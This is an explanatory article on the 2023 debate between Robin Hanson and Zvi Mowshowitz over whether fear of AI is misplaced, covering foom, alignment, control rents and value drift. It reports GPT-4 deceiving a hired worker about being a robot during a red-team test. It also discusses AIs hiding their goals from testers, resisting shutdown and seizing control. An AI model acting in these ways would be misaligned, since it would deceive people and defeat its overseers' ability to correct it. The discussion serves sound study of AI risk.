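# Zvi Mowshowitz and Robin Hanson on whether fear of AI is misplaced (2023)

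## What were Hanson and Mowshowitz disagreeing about in 2023?

Robin Hanson, an American economist, and Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on artificial intelligence, disagreed in 2023 about how much people should fear advanced AI. Both expected that somebody would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Hanson thought humans would probably do well afterward, and that holding the technology back would do more harm than good. Mowshowitz thought that AGI, if built the way companies were then trying to build it, had a serious chance of killing everyone. They argued in blog posts and in a filmed conversation. Much of what they said came from an older dispute between Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American researcher who has probably done more than anyone to spread the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

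Hanson and Mowshowitz disagreed about whether AI was a special danger. Hanson denied that it was. He thought a sudden takeover by one AI was very unlikely, and that much of the fear was of descendants with different values, who would come with or without machines. He also thought it was too early to learn much about controlling systems that nobody had built yet. Mowshowitz disputed each of these points. Still, the two agreed about a surprising amount. Hanson expected AI to dominate the economy, and he expected that the far future would repel most people alive today if they could see it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases Mowshowitz as remarking near the end of their conversation that Hanson already believes the things Mowshowitz usually has to persuade people of.

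### The two men

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. According to his university page, he has a doctorate in social science, master's degrees in physics and philosophy, and nine years' experience as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was also a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humanity, until it closed in 2024. Most readers know him from his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and from *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society whose workers are mostly "ems", computer copies of particular human minds. The book applies ordinary economics to that society, including its wages and city life. By 2023, then, Hanson had already spent years on a future in which artificial minds do nearly all the work and biological humans live off their investments.

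Mowshowitz became known as a professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. He writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, where he began a numbered weekly series on AI in early 2023. Each instalment runs to many thousands of words and covers the week's products, papers, podcasts and quarrels under separate headings, with his verdict on each. 80,000 Hours introduces him in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents* as a "superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine". His written replies to Hanson are short and scattered because of the series' format.

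Mowshowitz was already familiar with Hanson's views. He said in *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, that the old debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was how he got into "the rationalist discourse", meaning the online community that grew up around their blogs. He also shares much of Hanson's politics. In *AI #3* (2023), he wrote that most people who worry about AI killing everyone otherwise oppose most government intervention and want more scientific progress, and he counted himself among those who would love to learn that the worry was groundless.

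### The 2008 debate and its return

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then wrote on the same blog, argued about "foom", a scenario in which a single AI system suddenly goes from tiny compared with the world economy to more powerful than everything else combined. Yudkowsky thought this was a likely result of building an AI that could improve its own design, since each improvement would make it better at finding the next. Hanson replied that useful innovations are mostly small and spread between competitors, so even fast growth would lift many projects at once. Neither persuaded the other. Hanson recalled in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that this argument had drawn him into the subject. For years the question interested mainly specialists. Then OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and millions of people began using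 a machine that could write essays and computer code. Yudkowsky's warnings reached a wider audience through an interview on the podcast Bankless, which the commentator Richard Hanania says in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* startled him. Hanson thought chatbots were an odd reason for alarm, because they had so little in common with the self-improving agent of the foom scenario. According to Mowshowitz, Hanson and Yudkowsky each believed that the years since 2008 had supported his view, which suggests that they had never agreed on what evidence would count against either of them.

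### Four ideas behind the argument

Foom is the easiest of the four to picture. It would have happened if a start-up's program learned to redesign itself in the spring and by the summer could outproduce and outfight every government and company on Earth. Fast growth alone would not count as foom. If a thousand firms all doubled their output every month, the world would change very fast, but no single system would be able to overpower the others.

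Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or owners want it to pursue. A complaints program that earns a high score by closing complaints unread is misaligned. Yudkowsky uses the word more broadly. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #11* quotes his definition, which covers the whole problem of building very capable machines so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". A machine that faithfully carries out a terrible order is aligned in the first sense but not in Yudkowsky's. The two senses also help to explain why Hanson sounded so relaxed. In Lantz's paraphrase, Mowshowitz suggests to Hanson that Hanson thinks alignment is easy in the short run, where it means getting roughly acceptable behaviour out of the next products, and impossible in the long run, where it means guaranteeing that AIs never drift somewhere very strange.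 Hanson agrees and adds that he does not much mind the long-run part.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The usual example is a machine that is brilliant at engineering and politics but wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Mowshowitz grants that intelligence and decency may go together to some degree in humans. He says the thesis requires only that clever agents with arbitrary goals can exist and, for it to matter in practice, that they can arise under the right conditions. If the thesis is true, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself that it ought to be good, though any given AI may still have good goals.

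Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to be served by the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. OpenAI accepted the general point in its GPT-4 report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #4*. OpenAI wrote that the best plans for most possible objectives involve seeking power, because power helps with the objective and wards off threats to it.

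The same report described a test that became famous. Testers from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, had GPT-4 ask a hired worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model concluded that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse, and it told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The theory predicts this kind of deception as a means to an end. But people had set up the task, and the same testers found the model ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown in the wild. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had run the test but thought it far too weak to rely on, partly because the testers could not train the model further for these tasks and never had the final version.

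The classic case for doom combines the four ideas. Nothing guarantees that a very capable AI will share human goals, and nobody yet knows how to instil them reliably. Most other goals would give it reason to take resources that people need and to resist correction. If it also fooms, people will have no time to notice the problem, and nobody will be strong enough to stop it. Hanson directed most of his criticism at that last step.

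### Who answered whom

Hanson opened the exchange on 3 March 2023 with a blog post, "AI Risk, Again", restating his position for people alarmed by ChatGPT. On 7 March he added a paragraph answering the claim that a program trained to predict the next word could, with enough data and computing power, equal or surpass human beings. He argued that this would not be enough for foom, in which an AI rapidly improves itself. The system would also need to be very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI, and even then it might not succeed.

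Mowshowitz replied to Hanson by name the following week, in a brief and friendly section of *AI #3* under a heading for "relatively reasonable" sceptical views. He calls the post an excellent statement of Hanson's position. On his reading, Hanson sees AGI as another breakthrough like the first humans, farming and industry. Each of those came with vigorous competition, because coordination is hard and big innovations have many parts. Hanson also thinks large organisations are already superintelligences of a kind. He therefore concludes that the old pattern should continue, with enough respect for existing rights that biological humans "will do fine". Mowshowitz offers no counter-argument, but notes that Hanson's invitation to debate Yudkowsky again is still open and says he would love to see it.

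Mowshowitz makes his arguments later in the same post, in replies to other people. The longer reply is to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who doubted that the orthogonality thesis mattered much in practice. The shorter is to Nathan Braun, who had argued that humanity already lives with two superintelligent forces, evolution and capitalism, and could rely on capitalism to fight off a dangerous AGI. Braun's point resembles Hanson's comparison between AIs and large organisations, so Mowshowitz's reply to it gives some idea of how he would have answered Hanson. But Braun's claim was cruder, because he doubted that intelligence counts for very much at all, and Hanson's argument did not depend on that.

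Others did respond directly to "AI Risk, Again". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, by a writer who had long sided with Yudkowsky, rebuts it at length, starting with Hanson's forecast of economic growth. In *While I've written on this many times before*, a discussion of Hanson's post, one reader remarked that little seemed to have changed between Hanson and Yudkowsky over the years.

In April Hanson turned from foom to the motives behind fear of AI. His *Quillette* essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), published on 14 April, attributed the urge to treat AIs as alien partly to prejudice and partly to a fear of change that ignorance about future AIs makes worse. The next day Bankless, the podcast that had given Yudkowsky his audience, released its interview with Hanson, *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), and billed it as a sequel. By 17 April Hanson had also published the blog post "Most AI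 Fear Is Future Fear", whose title sums up his new argument.

Mowshowitz did not answer these at once. Later that week he mentioned the Bankless interview in a single line, criticised Hanson's opposition to regulating AI, and told his readers that he was holding off on various other posts by Hanson until he had worked out how to engage productively, ideally in discussion. They had that discussion, probably within the next few weeks, as part of a series of video conversations about AI that Hanson recorded first with the researcher Katja Grace, then with Mowshowitz, then with Aaronson. Aaronson says in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future* that his hour-long talk with Hanson was Hanson's idea.

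Mowshowitz seems not to have written a stand-alone rebuttal of Hanson in 2023, although he did write one of another economist, in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk*. He replied to Hanson in passages of his weekly posts and, much more fully, in the recorded conversation. Lantz warns that he has compressed and reworded both speakers, so his version is good evidence of their arguments but not of their exact words.

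### How close Mowshowitz stands to Yudkowsky

Mowshowitz's theoretical views are very close to Yudkowsky's. In *AI #3* he endorses an argument by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that human kindness grew out of accidental details of our ancestry and brains, so a machine that arose in another way could serve the same purposes kindness served for our ancestors without being kind. Mowshowitz is also nearly certain that everyone would die if somebody released an AGI onto the internet that was orders of magnitude smarter than people, acted at the speed of code, and chose its actions by their consequences for a goal that killing everyone would make easier to reach.

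Mowshowitz is less sure that all those conditions will hold, which gives him some hope. People may be unable to build anything so much smarter than themselves, or may hold back from doing it. They may also be able to build an AGI that does not pursue goals so relentlessly, or one whose goals are compatible with human survival. "I am not as despairing as some others," he writes, and he thinks there may be ways to design quite powerful systems that handle these problems, once people have solved a number of very hard ones. He does not name the others, but Yudkowsky must be among them, since by Hanania's account Yudkowsky had taken to telling people that there was basically nothing left to do. Mowshowitz's own estimate of the risk was high, at least ten times Aaronson's 2 per cent, but it still allowed for a good outcome.

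His pessimism also doesn't depend on foom. In April he wrote that even if people solved alignment at almost no cost, they would still compete by setting AIs loose with all sorts of agendas, and the most capable of those AIs would end up controlling the future.

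## Does the danger depend on one AI suddenly overtaking the world?

Hanson thought the danger of extinction depended very largely on foom. If AI developed as earlier technologies had, in many competing firms at once, he expected humans to lose their central place in the economy but to live well. He also thought foom very unlikely. In his interview with Hanania, he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at less than 1 per cent. Mowshowitz thought people could lose everything with or without foom, so persuading him that foom was unlikely would not have been enough to reassure him.

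### Hanson's future without foom

Hanson begins "AI Risk, Again" with economic growth. World output now doubles about every fifteen years. Growth has jumped to a much faster pace three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Extending that pattern, he expects another jump within the next few centuries. The transition would take roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months. He thinks AI is the most likely cause, whether as ems or as something more alien. He also gives a physical reason for that doubling time. A fully automated factory can make goods worth as much as itself in a few months, so factories that build factories could double at about that rate.

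This is a wild forecast by ordinary standards, since an economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Hanson relies on the growth being shared, as he did in 2008, rather than on AI being slow. He points out that large parts of the existing world sped up together even in the three great jumps.

Liron Shapira, an American entrepreneur who shares Yudkowsky's fears, questions in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* whether Hanson is entitled to extend the trend, because we have to understand the mechanism before we can tell which trend applies. If somebody dropped a 100-megaton bomb on New York, he argues, we would predict whether humanity would die out by working out the effects of the blast, not by consulting the history of economic growth. Hanson could fairly reply that a rough trend is better than no estimate. But the trend rests on only three past jumps, and his later argument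 that developers would have plenty of time to notice something was wrong depends on the transition taking about a decade.

The first jump is also an awkward precedent for Hanson. Neanderthals died out as *Homo sapiens* rose, leaving only some of their genes in us. This happened even though their replacement took thousands of years, far slower than foom. Mowshowitz similarly says in *AI #3* that the only earlier change comparable to AI may be the evolution of our own species, and that it was bad for the incumbents.

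### Can people afford to lose some control?

Hanson uses the term "control rents" for what the leaders of an organisation take for themselves because its owners, suppliers and customers cannot fully control them. A chief executive collects one by using the company jet for family holidays, and generals collect a much larger one by seizing a country. Hanson treats the size of these rents as a rough measure of how badly control is failing. He calls large organisations "super-intelligences" because they can do mental work far beyond any individual, and he says competition between them keeps their rents tolerable.

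Hanson grants that humans would find AI-run firms harder to control, because humans would be slower and less competent than the AIs and would have less in common with them than with human managers. But he thinks people could tolerate control rents, the share of output that managers take for themselves, two or even four times as high as now. For example, if managers now take 5 per cent of what a firm produces and AIs would take 20 per cent, everyone else's share would fall from 95 to 80 per cent, but a single doubling of output would more than make up for it. The AIs in some venture would occasionally stage the equivalent of a coup, but if each venture were a small part of the world, humans as a whole would still do fine.

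The arithmetic depends on a starting figure that Hanson does not give. If rents were already 30 per cent of output, a fourfold rise would make them exceed total output. The multiplier is also a guess. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* he notes that economists have found no support for the claim that rents grow with the gap in intelligence between AIs and humans. I would not put much weight on that lack of support, because economists have only been able to study people working for other people. Shapira accepts that big organisations are superintelligent in a sense, but he expects AIs to be much more intelligent than that, and he doubts that we can learn much about managing AIs from our success in managing groups of humans.

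Hanson's comfortable future also requires humans to own something. In the same essay he divides the world into the AIs, the people who own AIs or the things AIs need, such as land and energy, and everyone else, a group that includes almost everybody alive today. If AI took most jobs suddenly, this last group would lose their wages and most of their wealth, and without enough charity most humans might starve. Hanson's remedy is insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if that happened. So even on his account, the comfortable future depends on somebody buying the insurance in time.

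Hanson also thinks violence is possible without foom. A coalition of AIs and human allies might seize everyone else's property, and most people might then die. He thinks people refrain from such grabs today mainly because they fear punishment and worry that the winners of one grab will be the victims of the next. He points out that working adults could kill the retired and take their savings, and they don't. But workers expect to retire one day, while AIs don't expect to become human. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also doubts that law and property would keep protecting people in such a world.

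### What foom would require

Hanson thinks the worriers escape his reassuring picture only by assuming a chain of unlikely things about one small venture:

- It finds an extremely potent innovation and keeps rivals from using it throughout the explosion.
- Its system becomes far smarter than everything else in nearly all important areas.
- The system can manage its own enormous internal coordination problems.
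- The system is a full agent with its own plans and goals, rather than a tool.
- Its goals end up far from its owners' goals, although it tested well beforehand, and nobody notices in time.

He thinks the owners could fail to notice either because the explosion was too fast for them or because the system had formed its own intentions earlier and hidden them.

*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* adds that the innovation itself would have to be lumpy, meaning it came as one big step instead of many small ones. It would also have to improve abilities across a very wide range of tasks, and one project would have to keep it secret for a long time. Hanson says technologies with any one of these features are quite rare, and those with all three are rarer still.

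The strength of this argument depends on how independent the conditions are. Hanson does not give a probability for each, but if all five were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening would be about a quarter of 1 per cent, which is in line with his estimate. If instead the first had a 30 per cent chance and each of the others became 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones had happened, the total would be about 12 per cent. The second assumption is plausible, because a system that was very good at improving itself would probably become good at many other things, including coordination.

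The evidence on lumpiness is mixed. Yudkowsky had argued that humans outstripped chimpanzees mostly through better algorithms in the brain, which suggests that a few design changes can produce an enormous leap. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disputes this, citing two books. Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* persuaded him that humans pulled ahead mainly by getting better at passing on knowledge. He also cites Suzana Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Advantage* for the point that large primates already spend more than eight hours a day finding and eating food, so hunger rather than a missing algorithm may have kept their brains small. The commenter's argument helps Hanson, because knowledge that passes easily between people tends to reach rivals. It helps him less with AIs, which can copy what they learn to each other almost instantly and need not share it outside the firm.

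### Ten doublings

A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on speed and secrecy. Suppose one venture produces 0.1 per cent of world output, so everyone else together produces 999 times as much. The venture needs about ten doublings relative to the rest of the world to equal it, since ten doublings multiply its relative size by 1,024. That takes 30 months at one doubling every three months, or ten weeks at one a week.

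These have to be doublings relative to everyone else. If the whole economy doubles every three months, as Hanson forecasts, and the venture keeps pace, its share stays at 0.1 per cent. Its share grows only while it has something its rivals lack. If they need three months to copy its method, a venture that doubles its relative size every three months ends up with 0.2 per cent of world output, while one that doubles every week gets thirteen doublings and ends up with almost 90 per cent. Starting size matters much less, because a venture a tenth as big would need only three or four more doublings.

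We can't use Hanson's historical trend to judge which of these ventures is more realistic, because it describes the pace of whole economies, not single projects. His factory figure makes weekly doublings less plausible in anything that needs new buildings and machines. But software can copy itself in minutes, and an AI might gain money, research skill or access to other people's computers well before it had built a factory. Output is also only a proxy for power, since a system that could design a devastating weapon would be dangerous long before it produced half of the world's goods.

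### Mowshowitz's replies

Mowshowitz's written replies to these points in *AI #3* are addressed to other people, although they bear on Hanson's argument.

On testing, he tells a commentator named Nora that a sufficiently smart AI could appear to play a helpful character while pursuing something else. "You can and will be fooled," he writes. In his reply to Aaronson, he says developers are in effect growing many alien minds and killing off those that don't seem helpful while they are still weak, so the survivors will seem helpful whatever their goals. He adds that human schemers tend to leave clues, but that they, unlike these AIs, aren't being ruthlessly trained not to.

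In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson answers that humans also deceive when they can get away with it, so employers test them in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change quickly. He argues that AI companies have good reason to do the same, because most mistakes would harm them and their customers. Testing and monitoring work tolerably well with employees, but no employer puts a worker through thousands of rounds of correction, each of which might teach the worker either to behave better or merely to hide misbehaviour better. A company can also have a strong incentive to find an AI's hidden goal without having the means to find it.

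Mowshowitz lists the idea that several AIs will keep each other in check among bad arguments, without explaining there what is wrong with it. One reason can be found in his April remark that competition would itself hand the future to the most capable AIs. Competing firms treat customers well because they want the customers' money. Competing AIs would have no such reason to look after people with little left to offer, although Hanson would reply that people who owned capital would still have plenty. There may also be few competitors. A commenter on Shapira's post points out that three to five products dominate the markets for operating systems, browsers and search engines, and expects that one AI could well hold 40 per cent of its market, or even 80. A coup inside a venture of that size would be much harder to survive than the small coups Hanson had in mind.

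Mowshowitz's broadest argument, which he takes from the technologist Perry Metzger, is that people will have lost control of the future once there are entities better than them at almost everything. This argument does not depend on foom. Hanson accepts much of it, since he expects that humans might no longer be at the centre of running civilisation, but he denies that losing control would also mean losing their property and their lives. His case for this relies on the strength of institutions that humans built to restrain other humans, and showing that foom is unlikely does not strengthen that case.

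### Could the owners miss it?

Shapira also attacks Hanson's list of conditions. He argues that a superintelligence would not need to keep secrets from its rivals, because it could build a hugely productive economy of its own from scratch. He also argues that its abilities would far exceed what it needed to coordinate its own parts. Finally, he claims that a very capable system that looked like only a tool would contain a part that plans, so a small modification would turn it into an agent. Shapira later debated Hanson at length, and in *Robin Hanson AI X Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* he describes Hanson's position as unusually complex, with many beliefs that support each other.

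One of the first comments on the 2023 post sharply criticizes Shapira for repeatedly invoking a single dominant, extremely intelligent AI. The commenter is almost certainly Hanson, because he also defends "my estimating rates from historical trends". He argues that such an AI exists only after foom, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good objection to Shapira's claims about rivals and coordination, which describe a machine that has already won. It is weaker against his point about agency, which could apply to much less capable systems.

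Another commenter replied that ordinary human failings would be enough. The commenter said developers had no good way to measure which qualities of a model were dangerous, and no automatic mechanism to stop training when a model crossed some threshold. Even if they had a working one, managers with competitors close behind might have decided to carry on. Hanson answered that businesses track their revenue in great detail and would soon investigate if customers started leaving. The commenter did not expect a hostile superintelligence to hurt revenue before it was ready to take over.

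The commenter has the stronger argument. A company can learn from its revenue about faults that annoy customers, but an AI that hid its aims would have every reason to please them. Hanson also overestimates how well ordinary software is tested. A third commenter cites two flaws, neither of which was deliberately hidden. Heartbleed, in encryption software used across much of the internet, went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell, in another very common program, lasted about seven.

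Shapira's positive case for a fast takeoff is weaker. He argues that simple designs for extremely effective planning machines must exist, and asks why the path to the first of them should be long. But even if such designs exist, people might need to make many separate discoveries before they reach one. Hanson's complaint that Shapira was offering little more than logical possibility is right about the speed of takeoff.

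## Is fear of AI really fear that our descendants will have different values?

Fear of AI is partly fear that our descendants will have different values. Hanson is probably right that human values would change beyond recognition even if nobody built an AGI, and that many people who fear AI have not thought about this. But his argument works only if AIs will resemble us about as much as our distant human descendants will, and he did little to show that. Mowshowitz accepted much of Hanson's account of the fear but thought the fear was justified.

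According to Lantz, Hanson told Aaronson that when he pressed people on foom, a great many dropped that argument and said their real worry was that AIs would be different from us. Hanson wanted to know why that difference bothered them so much.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson made the argument in an April blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, and in his recorded conversations. It runs roughly like this:

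1. Human values have changed enormously and will go on changing, with or without AI.
2. AIs will inherit a good deal from us, because people will design and train them to fill human roles.
3. People nevertheless demand that AIs share their values much more closely than they demand it of their own grandchildren.
4. So the fear is mostly "future fear", a dislike of large long-term change whatever causes it, or else partiality, which means favouring one side of a difference because it is your own.

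The claim about human values rests on anthropology and on Hanson's growth forecast. Anthropologists have found that culture can shape people in very different ways. Hanson thinks cultural change has roughly kept pace with economic and technological change, which he expects to speed up more than fiftyfold within about a century. At fifty times today's pace, someone with forty years left to live would see as much change as two thousand years bring now. Value drift, the mostly unchosen change in what people care about over generations, would then happen within a single lifetime. We would share the world with descendants who were more powerful than us and wanted different things.

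Hanson finds three main differences between that future and foom. With foom, our successors are machines, the change comes faster, and a lone AI is less likely to respect the property of the humans it has overtaken. He doubts that the first matters much and finds the second implausible, but he grants the third. He also admits that a peaceful retirement for older humans is "far from assured" even without AI. One reader commented that all humans die in the foom scenario, a difference that seemed important and that Hanson had not clearly listed. In a note added to the post, Hanson asked how sure people were that human descendants would be much less likely to kill earlier generations. The question is fair, but the historical record favours human descendants, since past generations lived through some very violent changes without exterminating their elders.

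Hanson's evidence that people fear the future comes largely from his four decades among futurists and their audiences. He says most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until somebody describes it in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually protect themselves by calling the description science fiction, but ChatGPT made that harder. He thinks the public turned against nuclear energy fifty years ago for the same reason, because people could picture a nuclear future unusually vividly.

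If future fear were the main explanation, the people most afraid of AI should also tend to oppose nuclear power and genetic engineering. That may well be true of the general public, but Mowshowitz thinks holding back nuclear energy was a mistake, and one commenter on Hanson's post said that he and many of his friends welcomed new technology in general but feared AI. Hanson's theory therefore explains the public's alarm better than it explains the views of the people he was debating.

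In the *Quillette* essay, Hanson uses a harsher word, "othering", for marking out a group to treat with suspicion, exclusion or domination. People do this when they expect a conflict and think they will fare better united. But he argues that for the last few centuries we have usually gained more by trading with enemies than by trying to control or isolate them. He also thinks the fear could be self-fulfilling, because AIs that could resent being enslaved might revolt if frightened people refused to free them. He thinks freeing them would cost little, because AIs would be so easy to copy that competition would hold their wages near the cost of running them.

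### Ninety years of automation scares

Hanson had made a related point in March. He wrote that anxiety about automation has flared up roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive new machines set off a burst of activity, and many people wrongly feared that machines would soon take over all human labour.

That spacing implies only about three earlier scares, which are too few to generalise from with much confidence. Hanson also expects AI to dominate the economy at some point in the next few centuries. If this happened within three hundred years and the scares kept coming every thirty, about one in ten would be right about automation. Before anybody had looked at the machines themselves, a new scare would therefore have roughly a 10 per cent chance of being right. The earlier scares were about jobs, so their failure is a reason to doubt that full automation is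 close, but it is very little evidence about whether machines capable of it would be safe.

### Fertile and infertile factions

Hanson does not object to partiality in itself. In *Fertile Factions* (2023) he asks which kinds evolution could have favoured. He calls a faction "fertile" if its members carry more of your genes or your memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another) than the rest of the population. Ethnic groups, religions, professions and fandoms qualify. If you help your religion grow, you help spread many of your ideas.

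Your generation is an infertile faction, because the next generation will carry your genes and memes too. Earth is also an infertile faction. Nobody lives permanently anywhere else yet, so people on Earth could "win" against space humans today by forbidding anyone to leave. But if your relatives are a millionth of humanity and as likely as anyone else to emigrate, they will be about a millionth of the population both on Earth and off it. A ban would not raise their share, and it would keep the total population small. Hanson thinks we support such factions because evolution gave us a habit of backing particular fertile groups, which we stretched to include whoever resembles us. He compares this to the sex drive, which evolved because it produced children but now covers many kinds of sex that can't.

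Hanson puts opposition to AI in the same class. He counts artificial minds as descendants because they could carry our memes, share our loyalties and join our other factions.

The comparison with sex weakens his argument, though. Most people would keep using contraception after learning that it does nothing to spread their genes, and they would be right to, because we have no obligation to serve evolution's "purposes". Likewise, a preference for beings who can love or enjoy music is not a mistake just because evolution produced it by accident. Space humans are also an imperfect analogy for AIs, because they would carry our genes and, at least at first, our culture, while AIs would have none of our genes and might not keep our memes. A commenter on the post said that if artificial minds turned out to be completely alien, supporting them would be the end of our memes.

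### The conversation of May 2023

George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* dates the recording to 9 May 2023. It also lists two 2020 debates between Hanson and Mowshowitz, one about deliberate exposure to Covid and one about whether blackmail should be legal. In Lantz's paraphrase, they concede points quickly.

Mowshowitz and Hanson began by discussing how an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would judge the present. Mowshowitz thought that such a person would get over the shock and see a lot of good in it. They would obviously like the longer lives and better houses, and on reflection would also accept most of our values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson answered that they would still be offended that we have dropped their gods, talk back to our elders, and put romance above duty to family. Mowshowitz replied that many of the old values had been practical. He argued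 that people worshipped Apollo to get something in return, and would stop minding his neglect once they saw that neglecting him had no consequences. Hanson doubted that people held their views on marriage, war or death for practical reasons, and he thought argument seldom changed anybody's values.

Mowshowitz said he would be mostly content with a civilisation that filled the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, although he does not share them. He thought the same of most past human cultures, because of something about how biological humans work. This tolerance of human variety is hard to reconcile with the idea that he dislikes change as such.

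Hanson believed the economy could double every year and we would still adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever dominated the economy at the time. That is a large qualification, because his claim would still be true if AIs dominated the economy and humans failed to adapt.

Hanson next suggested that Mowshowitz was focusing on one difference, between biological humans and everything else, and holding AIs to a standard that nobody applies to grandchildren. Mowshowitz agreed that he was partial, but said that this was good and that having no preference about how the universe turns out would be worse. He said he would also be upset if his own grandchildren differed from him in the way he expected AIs to. He valued being biological partly as a proxy for other things, and if AIs reliably shared those things, he would have less reason to be partial against them.

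Hanson then brought up his infertile factions. Mowshowitz said he liked space humans, but he saw some sense in worrying that they might evolve out of our control, give up music and art, and come back to dominate us. He added that AIs would never have our genes. Hanson said they could still inherit our memes and some of our large choices, such as democracy or autocracy. Mowshowitz answered that nobody knew how to make that happen. Hanson said our AIs would surely be more like us than an alien species' AIs would be. Mowshowitz wasn't sure even that would be true if we botched the job.

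Hanson gave examples of things that last for historical reasons, such as the locations of cities and the choice of computer languages, and he expected a bigger economy to have more of them. But a city can stay where it is for two thousand years while everything its founders cared about disappears. Mowshowitz took the examples as a reason to decide which legacies matter and work out how to preserve them. Hanson warned that locking things in too early would stifle improvement, and that places that refuse to change lose out to places that change. Mowshowitz agreed that preservation had these drawbacks but was willing to accept them, even if it required some form of global governance.

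Near the end, Hanson compared AIs to grandchildren who ignore your instructions about the property you leave them. Mowshowitz said there was a wide range between being sad about what a grandchild did with your fortune and wishing the grandchild had never been born. He asked how bad an outcome would have to be before Hanson regretted building AI. Hanson said he would regret it if he thought the outcome was worse than humanity living on for some number of years and then dying out. Pressed for a plausible case, he said he found such judgements very hard to make. He did say that vast uniformity in every direction would disappoint him, because the universe already looks like that and he hopes for something better. He would be interested if the AIs made something intricate out of the universe.

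Hanson agrees that some AI futures would be worse than no AI, but he and Mowshowitz disagree about how likely those futures are and which ones they include. Hanson might consider a galaxy of intricate machinery in which nobody felt anything no worse than having no AI, and he might say the same of a galaxy whose builders had killed every human being.

Mowshowitz observed that most people would oppose AI if they expected what Hanson expects. Hanson agreed, but said this was only because most people would oppose any future if they understood how strange it would be. He wanted to bet against them, though he said this was not quite the same as being confident they were wrong. He said our ancestors would have made the same choice if they had known what was coming, and we would not exist as a result.

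### Does explaining the fear show that it is mistaken?

Explaining why people hold a belief does not normally show that the belief is false. Someone may fear dogs because one bit them at the age of four, and the dog in front of them may still be dangerous. Carlsmith's essay *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024) reconstructs Hanson's reasoning in a way that avoids this error. Worried people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are likelier to commit murder or seize property, and likelier to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson says neither is true. If he is right, the extra fear has no basis in fact, and arbitrary partiality is a natural explanation for it. Hanson's charge that worried people are "othering" AIs therefore depends on his being right about what AIs will be like.

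Carlsmith also rejects the cruder accusation that fear of AI is prejudice against silicon. Yudkowsky and those close to him are generally willing to care about the welfare of a conscious machine. Some differences also warrant fear. If Bob, unlike you, likes to murder people, you can reasonably keep him away from your children.

Hanson's argument depends on AIs turning out more like us than people worried about AI expect. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't support this well enough. Hanson moves too quickly from companies training AIs to fit into a human economy to AIs having roughly human values. He also assumes too readily that laws will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power. If fear of punishment is what mainly keeps the peace, as Hanson believes, humans might no longer be strong enough to enforce it.

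A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson with a different argument, that people who fear AI also assume AIs would act as one bloc. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, the commenter said, but they don't because they have no common cause. Another reader replied that division among AIs helps us only if many of them are reliably on our side, and that otherwise the result for humans looks much the same. The reply is persuasive, because two armies that care nothing for a village can destroy it while fighting each other.

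Carlsmith is more interested in the other half of Hanson's case, that future humans will differ from us more than the worriers expect. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by us once they had thought about it. But he grants the claim for the sake of argument, and even supposes that human values would drift until the world our descendants made was worthless to us. He says this would be a reason to want more control over how human values drift, but would not make AI any less alarming.

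Hanson usually replies by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancients failed to fix our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test because almost any being is glad to have its own values. Even creatures devoted to maximising suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented their existence. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, on full reflection, would be glad that they had failed. If Aristotle could be brought to see that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't use that answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed, so he ends up recommending a future that we might find horrifying even after we understood it completely.

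Carlsmith still feels uneasy about shaping the values of everyone who comes after us, and he credits Hanson with noticing the problem. His essay is the best treatment of Hanson's argument because he takes that unease seriously without treating it as a refutation.

### Is human drift as wide as the range of AI values?

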